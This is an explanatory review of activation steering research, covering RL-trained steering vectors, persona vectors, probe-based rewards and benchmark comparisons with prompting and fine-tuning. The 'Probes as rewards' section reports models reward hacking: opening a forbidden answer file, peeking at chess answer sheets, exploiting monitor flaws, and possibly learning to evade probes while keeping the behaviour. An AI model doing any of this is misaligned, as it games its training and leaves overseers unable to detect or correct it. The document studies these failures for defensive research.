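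Lambert emphasises that RLHF evaluates complete responses, while supervised fine-tuning adjusts one token at a time, and that RLHF also trains the model to avoid bad responses. Difference-in-means uses negative examples too, but it doesn't involve scoring the steered model's output. It also has no equivalent of the KL penalty, so the formula h + αv has no term that penalises a steering strength α large enough to make the text incoherent.

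All these advantages depend on the reward model. If the people who compared responses often preferred ones that agreed with them, RLHF would make the language model more likely to agree with a user who says that 7 × 8 is 54.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can choose the training objective separately from which parameters to train. For example, RePS trains a steering vector on preference pairs, and developers can also train steering vectors with reinforcement learning while keeping the model's original weights frozen.

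In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. They added one trainable vector at the end of every layer. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusted the vectors to make the successful solutions more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

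They trained each of four models separately on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), then tested each trained version on both sets. This gives 16 comparisons between the vectors and full reinforcement learning of the weights. The vectors did at least as well in six and scored 1.0 to 6.9 percentage points lower in the other ten. When trained and tested on GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% accuracy to 73.8% with vectors and 78.9% with full training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 87.2% with either method.

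A later study by some of the same researchers, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Vectors at all layers | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

The starting figures come from choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, as in training. If the untrained models always choose the most likely token, they score 24.8% and 21.5%, so part of the gain comes from making the models' choices less random.

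The researchers also trained a vector at one layer at a time, which made the effects easier to trace. In Qwen, the vector at the last layer mainly raised the probability of starting the solution with the word "To". When they added "To" to the end of each prompt, the original model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. At the second-to-last layer, the Qwen vector also raised the probability of words about the process of solving the problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

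*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* concludes that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has. The results support this for the problems tested, because a constant vector at each layer has little room to store new mathematical knowledge. But the conclusion partly assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features. The models were also small, and harder tasks may require changes that no constant vector can make.

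These experiments are good evidence that a steering vector can achieve much of what reinforcement learning achieves in mathematics, but they are not evidence that it can replace RLHF. They reward correct answers, which a program can check and which involve none of the trade-offs that human preferences do. None of the experiments described so far compares steering with a full RLHF process, and such comparisons appear to be very rare. A fair test would give both methods the same human preference data and measure how well each handles cases in which the right behaviour depends on context.

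### What preference training leaves intact

Steering a model after RLHF works only if the model still has useful directions to steer along. Some evidence suggests that post-training preserves many of them. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis already had a related effect in base models, which have had no post-training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested the same idea by moving reasoning vectors between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Vectors trained on the base models gave the instruction-tuned versions 55% to 94% of the benefit of vectors trained on those versions directly. Transfer from the instruction-tuned versions to the base models was weaker, at 28% to 38%.

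Vectors can also fail to transfer. Those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical training, reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A developer therefore can't assume that an old vector will work after further training, even if the architecture stays the same.

Neither finding isolates the effect of preference training, because instruction-tuned models have usually gone through supervised fine-tuning as well. A cleaner test would compare the effects of the same vectors on a model just before and just after its RLHF or DPO stage.

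The KL penalty limits changes in the probabilities of responses, but two networks can give similar probabilities while using quite different activations. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning often preserves general abilities, and gives the example of Tülu 3, which kept its performance across a broad set of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. This is only indirect evidence of what remains inside the model, because it comes from what the model can do.

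### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Developers can also use steering vectors during training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to monitor and control traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations in responses where it was told to show a trait and in responses where it was told to avoid it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure to models without post-training. It combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction to get 100 responses for each trait.

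A developer can use steering vectors to check how fine-tuning changes a model's character. The developer runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and measures how far the average activation has moved along each vector. If it has moved towards sycophancy, the training examples may have had an effect the developer didn't intend.

Preventative steering tries to stop this by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The bias formula shows why this could work. Suppose the training examples would normally shift activations by (2,4). Of this, (0,3) is the skill the developer wants, and (2,1) is sycophancy that the examples also contain. If the software adds (2,1) throughout training, the weights only need to learn the remaining (0,3). When the software stops adding the vector, the model keeps the skill without the sycophancy.

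The gradient formula for trained vectors leads to the same conclusion. Training changes little when the model already gives the correct token a high probability. A steered model already tends to write sycophantic text, so training on sycophantic examples changes its weights less.

In this simple linear case, subtracting (2,1) after ordinary fine-tuning would give the same result. Real networks are not linear, and Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering damaged general ability less than subtracting the vector during generation. Preventative steering also needs no special software once training ends. But the developer has to know which trait to guard against and choose a suitable strength. In the example, adding (3,1.5) instead of (2,1) would lead the weights to learn a shift of (−1,−0.5), making the final model less agreeable than it was before fine-tuning.

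The same intervention might also affect behaviour that the persona vector doesn't measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, examines this for sycophancy and hallucination vectors at strengths from 0 to 3. It tests compliance with harmful requests and general knowledge as well as the traits themselves. It compares preventative steering with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but it tests steering during generation on the original model, without the fine-tuning. The audit can therefore reveal side effects of preventative steering, but not which steering method better repairs a model trained on bad examples.

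Inoculation prompting is a similar technique that uses words. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out afterwards. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to stop models from cheating during reinforcement learning, found that it gave only modest protection. The results varied a lot between runs, and performance on the task could suffer.

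*VSPO* (2026) uses vectors during training for the opposite purpose, to teach a behaviour. It adds steering to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. Steering makes the responses vary in the behaviour, so the algorithm has examples to reward or penalise. The aim is to build the behaviour into the weights so that it persists without steering.

### Probes as rewards

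A model trained by reinforcement learning may find a way to earn a high reward without doing what the developer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A probe can sometimes detect this from the model's activations. Developers can use that signal in the reward itself, for example by subtracting a penalty:

reward = task score − λ × probe score

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Training still changes the weights, but the direction inside the model helps determine which responses training reinforces. Probes suit this use because they tend to be better at detecting a concept than at steering towards it.

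Goodfire announced a method of this kind on 5 November 2026. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles. The researchers gave them a file containing the answers and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time, but they almost never did when training included a penalty based on a reward-hacking probe.

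The difference carried over to a new task, in which Goodfire trained the models on chess problems that came with an answer sheet. The model without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model with it. Goodfire also reports that penalising an internal representation of sycophancy made a model less agreeable.

All the models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author, expects the method to work better on larger models because they should represent concepts more cleanly, but larger models may also get better at evading a probe. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical value depends partly on whether it justifies the human effort needed to identify the right internal patterns.

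The answer-file experiment may also make probes look more necessary than they are, because a log of which files the model opened would reveal the cheating. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about hacks that are visible in a model's output. In that experiment, the hacks that appeared during training tended to be obvious. Subtle hacks, where a probe would be most useful, almost never occurred, so training had no chance to reinforce them. Probes are better suited to sycophancy, because no log can show why a model agreed with someone.

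More seriously, training could teach a model to avoid detection by the probe without changing the behaviour. The probe in the earlier example, with direction (1,1), classifies an activation as positive if its two numbers add up to more than about 2.5. It detects the activation (3,2), which adds up to 5. Training could change that activation to (3,−1), which adds up to 2, so the probe would no longer detect it. If later layers use only the first number, the behaviour would stay the same, and the developer would have lost a way of monitoring it.

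Some researchers therefore think that nobody should train on internal signals. Fel replies that a pattern that moves is not necessarily lost, because in Goodfire's experiments a recalibrated probe could detect it again. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes to reduce hallucinations, and the probe remained usable as a monitor after training.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but adding its score to the reward made the model's performance collapse. They argue that the outcome depends on how developers design the reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch reward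 hacking. Penalising flagged responses in that benchmark reduced reward hacking more than screening them out, but it also made inaccurate monitors more harmful to coding performance.

A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how safe it is to use as a reward. Developers would need to keep checking the probe against the model's behaviour as the model changes, ideally with a second measure that isn't used in training.

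## Direct tests of steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Most experiments on steering compare a new vector with older ones, but a developer choosing between methods needs to know how vectors compare with prompts and fine-tuning on the same targets and scoring. *AxBench*, which Stanford researchers released in January 2025, made that comparison for hundreds of concepts, and several later papers have reused or challenged its results.

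### Five hundred concepts

The targets are short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from labels that a language model wrote for SAE features in Gemma 2. The researchers sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that include the concept, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers served as negative examples.

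The researchers then tested whether each method could work the concept into answers to general requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of user instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before each request. For fine-tuning, they trained on the 72 positive answers. For steering, they edited one layer and tried 14 strengths for each concept. They used five requests to choose the best strength and five others to score the method.

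A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it dealt with the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it also runs from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
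| SFT, all weights | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

Prompting came first overall, but its lead comes from the larger model. LoReFT did equally well in the smaller one. The SFT result covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts, because training all the weights for every concept took too much compute. Its score of 0.676 is therefore comparable with the first column but not with prompting's 0.894.

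The researchers also measured how often each method beat the SAE feature on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win. In the paper's table, the win rates are 94.5% for prompting, 82.5% for LoRA, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 58.7% for DiffMean. The paper's text instead gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, without explaining the difference. With either set of figures, ReFT-r1 is close to LoRA or ahead of it, and DiffMean is only modestly better than an SAE feature.

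### How the score treats one weak result

For three scores a, b and c, the harmonic mean is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Here are some invented answers to a request for a pasta recipe when the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward recipe with a forced mention of the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
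| Good recipe that works the bridge in, with some clumsy sentences | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Excellent recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Bridge bridge bridge" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The excellent recipe has a higher ordinary mean than the awkward one but a lower harmonic mean. Using the harmonic mean makes sense for a test of control, since a method shouldn't get credit for leaving the model's behavior unchanged or for ruining its text.

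The benchmark's averages work much more like pass rates than like measures of how well a concept comes across. An answer with no zeros on the three measures scores at least 1, so a method's average can't be lower than its share of such answers. DiffMean's average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76% of its answers scored zero on at least one measure. For prompting, the share is at least about 11%.

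Choosing a steering strength means trading how clearly the concept appears against how relevant the answer is to the request. In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made answers less relevant. At the earlier layers, the concept score rose with strength only up to a point, then fell.

### Where steering ends and fine-tuning begins

LoReFT (low-rank linear representation fine-tuning), which came second, leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a low-rank edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens. *AxBench* counts it as fine-tuning, but it is a form of steering if steering means editing activations without changing the weights.

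Counting it as steering reverses one of the benchmark's conclusions, because the best steering score becomes 0.741, which is higher than LoRA's. If steering means only adding a single vector, the best score is ReFT-r1's 0.543, which is below LoRA's. Prompting has the highest overall score under both definitions.

Whether a method is trained matters more than whether it changes activations or weights. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean both steer by adding one vector and use the same examples, but ReFT-r1's vector is trained, while DiffMean's is computed without training. ReFT-r1 scored 0.304 higher than DiffMean and only 0.072 lower than LoRA, which changes the weights.

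The supervised steering vector is an exception, because it came last despite having nearly the same training objective as SFT. The way the benchmark sets steering strength may partly explain this result. It scales most vectors to length one, then multiplies them by the chosen strength and by the concept's largest detection score. The supervised vector keeps the length it learned in training, so the same multiplication could make the steering too strong. The researchers don't test this explanation, and they report that the vector was also hard to steer with at length one. Later work has shown that constant vectors trained on examples can score far higher than its 0.026.

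### Broad aims and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that covers three domains, with targets at three levels of specificity. An instruction to write "hooray", for example, is more specific than an instruction to sound enthusiastic, which a model can follow in many ways.

| Domain | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
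|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Show autonomy | Describe decisions as one's own | Use "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | Show enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Use "hooray" |
| Language features | Be more redundant | Paraphrase a point straight after making it | Use "(i.e.," |

There are eight targets at each level in each domain, 72 in all. Every target has 70 question-and-answer pairs for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. One answer in each pair fits the target and the other does the opposite, and their wording is as similar as possible. A language model rewrote the questions so that they wouldn't hint at the target.

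GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for concept, instruction following and fluency, this time from 0 to 4. The overall score is again the harmonic mean of these scores. The table gives averages over the three domains for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
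| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

Prompting was best overall, but DiffMean and RePS matched it on broad aims. For exact wording, DiffMean was no better than doing nothing. Xu and colleagues report that DiffMean fell from 2.76 to 0.07, based on averages by level that include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which they built separately.

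Results were similar for the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On broad aims, DiffMean averaged 2.69 and 2.68, close to the plain prompt's 2.75 and 2.85. Adding three example pairs raised the prompt's scores to 3.08 and 3.33, so DiffMean roughly matches prompting in those models only when the prompt has no examples. On exact wording, DiffMean scored 0.14 and 0.16, while RePS scored about 1.0 in both models.

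For 18 of the 24 exact-wording targets in Gemma, the search for DiffMean's steering strength settled on 1, the lowest value selected for any target. At these settings, the answers were about as relevant and fluent as unsteered ones, but they rarely contained the required words, so DiffMean scored near zero.

In the simplified last-layer model, a constant vector multiplies a token's odds by the same factor at every position, which may explain why it struggles here. Suppose "hooray" is a single token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each position in a 200-token answer. Multiplying its odds by 500 produces about one "hooray" per answer on average, at a random point. Multiplying them by 5,000 produces nine or ten. With a prompt, the model can place the word where it fits and take account of whether it has already used it.

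This can't be the whole explanation, because RePS also adds a constant vector and scored 1.92 on the same targets, though its vector was trained for its effect on the output.

Xu and colleagues think the effect of specificity helps explain why prompting did so well in *AxBench*, whose SAE labels often describe narrow concepts. This is plausible, but nobody has sorted the 500 concepts by level of specificity to check. Specificity is also not the only factor, because prompting also did better on broad reasoning patterns, such as drawing conclusions deductively from stated premises. On these, DiffMean scored 2.04 in Gemma and RePS 2.69, while the plain prompt scored 3.08 and the prompt with examples 3.60. The gap was wider in Qwen and Llama. Adding a vector seems better suited to changing how an answer sounds than how the model reasons.

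### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The low SAE score in *AxBench* attracted attention because researchers had hoped that SAEs would supply steering vectors for thousands of concepts without labelled data. *AxBench* attributes part of the low score to inaccurate feature labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents sports scores, it will fail a test about baseball even if it steers the model well towards sports scores. *AxBench* also tested features chosen by how well they classified the examples, but the score was still low, at 0.157.

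Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied in May 2026 with a different way of labelling features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, physics and sports, where users tag their questions by topic. A feature counts as active on a post if it is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. The researchers then look for features that are active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. Their matching score is

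F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the feature is active, FN the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it is active. The weight w increases the penalty for false positives. For a tag on 1% of posts, the paper's setting makes w about 10.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, 100 of them tagged "baseball", and a feature is active on 80 of those and on 10 others. Raising w, the weight on false alarms, from 1 to 10 lowers the feature's score from 160/190 (0.84) to 160/280 (0.57). A feature that misses the same 20 posts but has no false alarms scores 0.89 with either weight. The reasoning behind the heavy penalty is that people often leave out a relevant tag but seldom add an irrelevant one. A feature that is active on many untagged posts may be responding to passing mentions, and the penalty favours features that respond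 only when a topic dominates a post.

Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered the features by an estimate of their effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, whereas the original test used layers 20 and 31. They also used SAEs with fewer active features per token and clamped the chosen feature's weight to a fixed value instead of adding a multiple of its direction. To keep the SAE's approximation errors out of the model, they added back the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reproduce.

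On several forums, the resulting features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. They still scored below prompting, although most of the gap disappeared when the researchers measured only whether the concept was present. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the choice of features. Removing the estimate of output effects lowered scores only slightly, and SAEs with more active features did about as well as sparser ones. The selected features also scored higher than randomly chosen ones when both kept their original labels.

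The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and the SAE score from the new ones. The new concepts are probably easier, since prompting also improved on them. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute that improvement to simpler labels, and LoRA might have improved too if they had trained it on the same tags. They also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this choice is unlikely to explain the SAE improvement.

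The reply shows that the original score of 0.165 underestimates what well-chosen SAE features can do, but not that they beat the alternatives, despite the claim in its subtitle that they can outperform simple baselines. Selecting features this way also requires labelled text, which removes part of the original appeal. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product. For researchers, successful steering is evidence that a feature's label describes something the feature causes, not just something that tends to occur alongside it.

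### Better-trained vectors

Researchers have had more success improving the vectors through training. In July 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, the benchmark paper's first author, reviewed the newer methods in *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025). Wu judged that they were promising and had narrowed the gap, but still did less well than prompting on *AxBench*.

He made an exception for suppression, where the aim is to keep a concept out of the model's answers. Users can often get around a prompt that forbids a topic by writing a cleverer prompt, but RePS withstood such attacks. At suppressing concepts, it matched vectors trained with the ordinary language-modelling objective on Gemma 2 and outperformed them on larger Gemma 3 models. Tests that only ask the model to include a concept don't measure this advantage.

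The strongest results since then come from applying vectors at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement, which imitates a prompt's effect, slightly outscored prompting on both Gemma models. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* by Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested a simpler edit, a shift adapter that learns one constant vector for each layer and adds it at every token.

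They trained a shift adapter and a rank-8 LoRA for each of the 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and compared both with vectors computed without training. The last column shows the number of concepts on which each method scored above zero.

| Method | Score | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Concepts above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 90 |
| DiffMean, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 |
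| Shift adapter | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 |
| LoRA | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 |

LoRA's lead over the shift adapter was small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.072. Most of the lead came from more relevant answers. DiffMean did poorly because the concept rarely appeared, and steering harder didn't help. Doubling the strength of the every-layer version cut its score from 0.207 to 0.017 because the text became incoherent.

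These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because the answers were 64 tokens long instead of 128 and the requests were different. There was also no prompting baseline, so the results don't show that a shift adapter beats a prompt. DiffMean at layer 20 still scored almost the same as before, 0.180 against 0.178, while LoRA rose from 0.641 to 0.914. Gröger and colleagues may have chosen a better learning rate for LoRA, in which case the original benchmark understated what fine-tuning can do. Shorter answers might also help a strongly trained model more than a barely steered one, because the text has less room to deteriorate.

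#### How much of LoRA is a constant

Beyond this benchmark, the shift adapter raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746 across 17 classification and question-answering tasks and 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Rank-8 LoRA reached 0.745, and training all the weights under the same protocol reached 0.718. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

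To find out why a constant does so well, Gröger and colleagues divided each LoRA update into an average and a remainder. The rank-1 example in the previous section added (2,1), (6,3) and (0,0) to three inputs. The average is about (2.67, 1.33), and each input's remainder is its own change minus that average. Giving every input only the average change preserved 85% of LoRA's improvement on the 17 tasks, while giving each input only its remainder preserved 61%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either part alone can produce some of the same improvement.

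A constant vector still can't teach the model everything LoRA can. In one test, the right answer depended on the number of vowels in a list of made-up words, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The shift adapter scored 0.37 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.36 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, while a rank-64 LoRA reached 0.55 and 0.52. A linear classifier couldn't recover the answer from the original models' activations either. The shift adapter usually did well on rules that the classifier could recover, such as one based on the first letter.

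Early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B showed the same limit. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA could get the model to answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but the shift adapter did so in only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter reached 38 to 41. A constant vector seems to work only when the model has already developed the ability, while LoRA can add some of what is missing. Concept benchmarks are therefore a favourable test for constant vectors, since mentioning a bridge or a programming language requires no new ability.

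Gröger and colleagues also compared training with putting worked examples in the prompt. With the final OLMo-2-7B model, the shift adapter produced 88 to 93 of 100 languages, writing systems and formats, LoRA produced 90 or 91, and two examples in the prompt produced 82. The adapters learned from answers the model had given when explicitly told to show each behaviour, and the researchers kept only the behaviours for which that instruction had worked, so the result isn't evidence against prompting in general.

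Training also produced much better vectors than direct extraction on nine behaviours in the 18 models. The shift adapter scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for the best extracted vector. The gap varied so much between styles that a result for one can be a poor guide to another. Extracted vectors almost matched the adapter at making answers use bullet points (0.88 against 0.89) but had hardly any effect on whether the models answered in French (0.01 against 0.43).

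### Models, judges and concepts

These comparisons used small models, and size appears to matter. In *AxBench*, prompting scored about 0.36 higher with the 9-billion-parameter model than with the 2-billion-parameter one, while DiffMean hardly changed and ReFT-r1 and LoRA did slightly worse. The advantage of Prompt Steering Replacement over prompting also shrank, from 0.140 to 0.045. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so prompting may be further ahead in frontier models. But two sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a trend, and the best steering layers and strengths could also change with size.

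Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to read much into prompting's lead when studying whether a direction represents a concept. But a developer who wants a certain behaviour can treat that training as part of what makes prompts effective.

The language-model judges are accurate enough to establish the large differences. Xu and colleagues had people score 432 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and the judge's. The correlation was highest for exact wording (0.96), where DiffMean did worst, and lower for broad aims (0.81). The 0.04 difference between DiffMean and the plain prompt on broad aims in Gemma is too small to show which is better.

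The judge's mistakes matter more in the Stanford benchmark because a zero on any one of the three scores reduces an answer's overall score to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the concept but received a concept score of 0. If the other two scores are 2, giving a 1 instead of a 2 for the concept lowers the overall score from 2 to 1.5, while giving a 0 lowers it to 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods. Errors that affect all methods equally would lower the scores without changing how the methods rank.

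GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training answers in *AxBench* and is also the benchmark's judge. If it misinterprets a vague label the same way in both roles, a method that learns from its answers will score well for reproducing the mistake. SAE features don't learn from those answers, so they don't get this advantage. This problem is harder to rule out, but human scores for a sample of answers from every method would show how much it affects the results.

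The choice of concepts limits what the results mean for safety. Inserting a topic into an unrelated answer is easy to judge, but it is quite different from making a model honest or less sycophantic. SteerEval's personality targets are closer to those goals. On broad personality aims, DiffMean scored slightly above a plain prompt in all three models, but it scored below the prompt in all three on broad sentiment aims. SteerEval doesn't test safety-critical behaviour, long conversations, tool use or more than one target at a time.

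The fine-tuning results also depend on the amount of data. *AxBench* provides only 72 positive answers per concept, so it tests whether a method can learn from a small dataset. Full fine-tuning might do much better with thousands of examples. SteerEval has no fine-tuning baseline, and neither benchmark includes RLHF, so the results don't show whether steering could replace a full post-training process. The evidence does support trying a prompt first when the target is easy to describe, and training a vector rather than averaging activations when a prompt doesn't work.

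## How reliably steering works across inputs, prompts and tasks

Benchmark scores average over many inputs, so they can hide failures on individual ones. A developer who plans to leave a steering vector switched on also needs to know how often it backfires and whether it still works when the prompt changes.

### Steerability

Much of the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, because the effect of steering is easy to measure there. One answer, y⁺, shows the behaviour and the other, y⁻, does not. The model gives each answer token a score, and the measure is the difference:

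m = score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)

If the model has to pick one of the two, m is the log-odds that it picks the answer with the behaviour. The researcher records m at several steering strengths and fits a straight line:

m(α) ≈ m(0) + sα

The slope s is the steerability. With a slope of 2, each extra unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds. A slope near zero means steering has little effect. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because steering makes the behaviour less likely when it should do the opposite.

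Suppose the unsteered model is undecided on two questions, one with a slope of +2 and the other with a slope of −1.

| | Slope | Probability of the behaviour, α = 0 | Probability of the behaviour, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +2 | 50% | 88% |
| Question 2 | −1 | 50% | 27% |
| Average | +0.5 | 50% | 57.5% |

The vector works very well on question 1 but backfires on question 2, so on average it appears weak but helpful. A higher strength makes both effects larger. At α = 2, the probabilities are 98% for question 1 and 12% for question 2.

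### Forty behaviours in two chat models

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steerability varies across inputs. They used 40 datasets, mostly from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models' personas and attitudes. For each dataset, they computed a CAA vector from 40% of the questions, tested it on another 50%, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model at one layer each, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

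For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. Where steering worked well, as in a dataset about whether the model accepts correction, most slopes clustered around one positive value. Where it worked badly, as in a dataset about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes often formed two clusters, one of which was below zero in some datasets. On several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

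The multiple-choice format caused some of these failures. The answer that shows the behaviour is (A) in some questions and (B) in others. A vector added at the last layer could only favour one letter, so it would fail on half the questions. A vector added in the middle of the network works only if the later layers turn "more of this behaviour" into the letter of the answer that shows it.

The models were often easier to steer towards the behaviour when its answer had a particular letter, even though Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random, so that each was the behaviour's answer about equally often. That letter was B in the dataset about correction and A in one about self-awareness. In questions with yes-or-no answers, steering towards "Yes" was usually easier. These preferences could produce the slopes in the table above. For example, if the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the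 slope and the letter adds or subtracts 1.5, the slope is either 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 or 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

A developer can't remove this bias by balancing the training data, because Tan and colleagues balanced theirs and still found it. Correcting the model's usual preference for one letter doesn't help either, because it changes m(0) but not the slope.

The answer's letter and wording explained a large share of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Free-form text would therefore avoid some of the failures, but probably not all. Tan and colleagues suggest other possible causes. The dataset may be too small or poorly written, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or a single name may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately.

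### Transfer to changed prompts

A deployed model receives many system prompts and user messages, and a developer can't compute a new vector for each. Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors transfer between prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In some tests they computed the vector from unmodified questions and applied it when the user asked for more or less of the behaviour. In others they computed the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

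Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be just as high if steerability had halved on every dataset. Average steerability did fall when the prompt changed, particularly for Qwen.

Tan and colleagues measure how much of its effect a vector keeps on a given dataset by dividing its slope under the new prompt by the slope of a vector computed under that prompt. If the slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75% of the effect. Vectors tended to keep more of their effect when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the share retained was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

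Even a weak relationship of this kind is inconvenient, because developers usually steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do. Suppose a developer computes a vector against sycophancy under a neutral prompt. The vector would be most useful under a system prompt that tells the model to keep customers happy, but that prompt also changes the model's behaviour the most, so the vector may transfer less well there.

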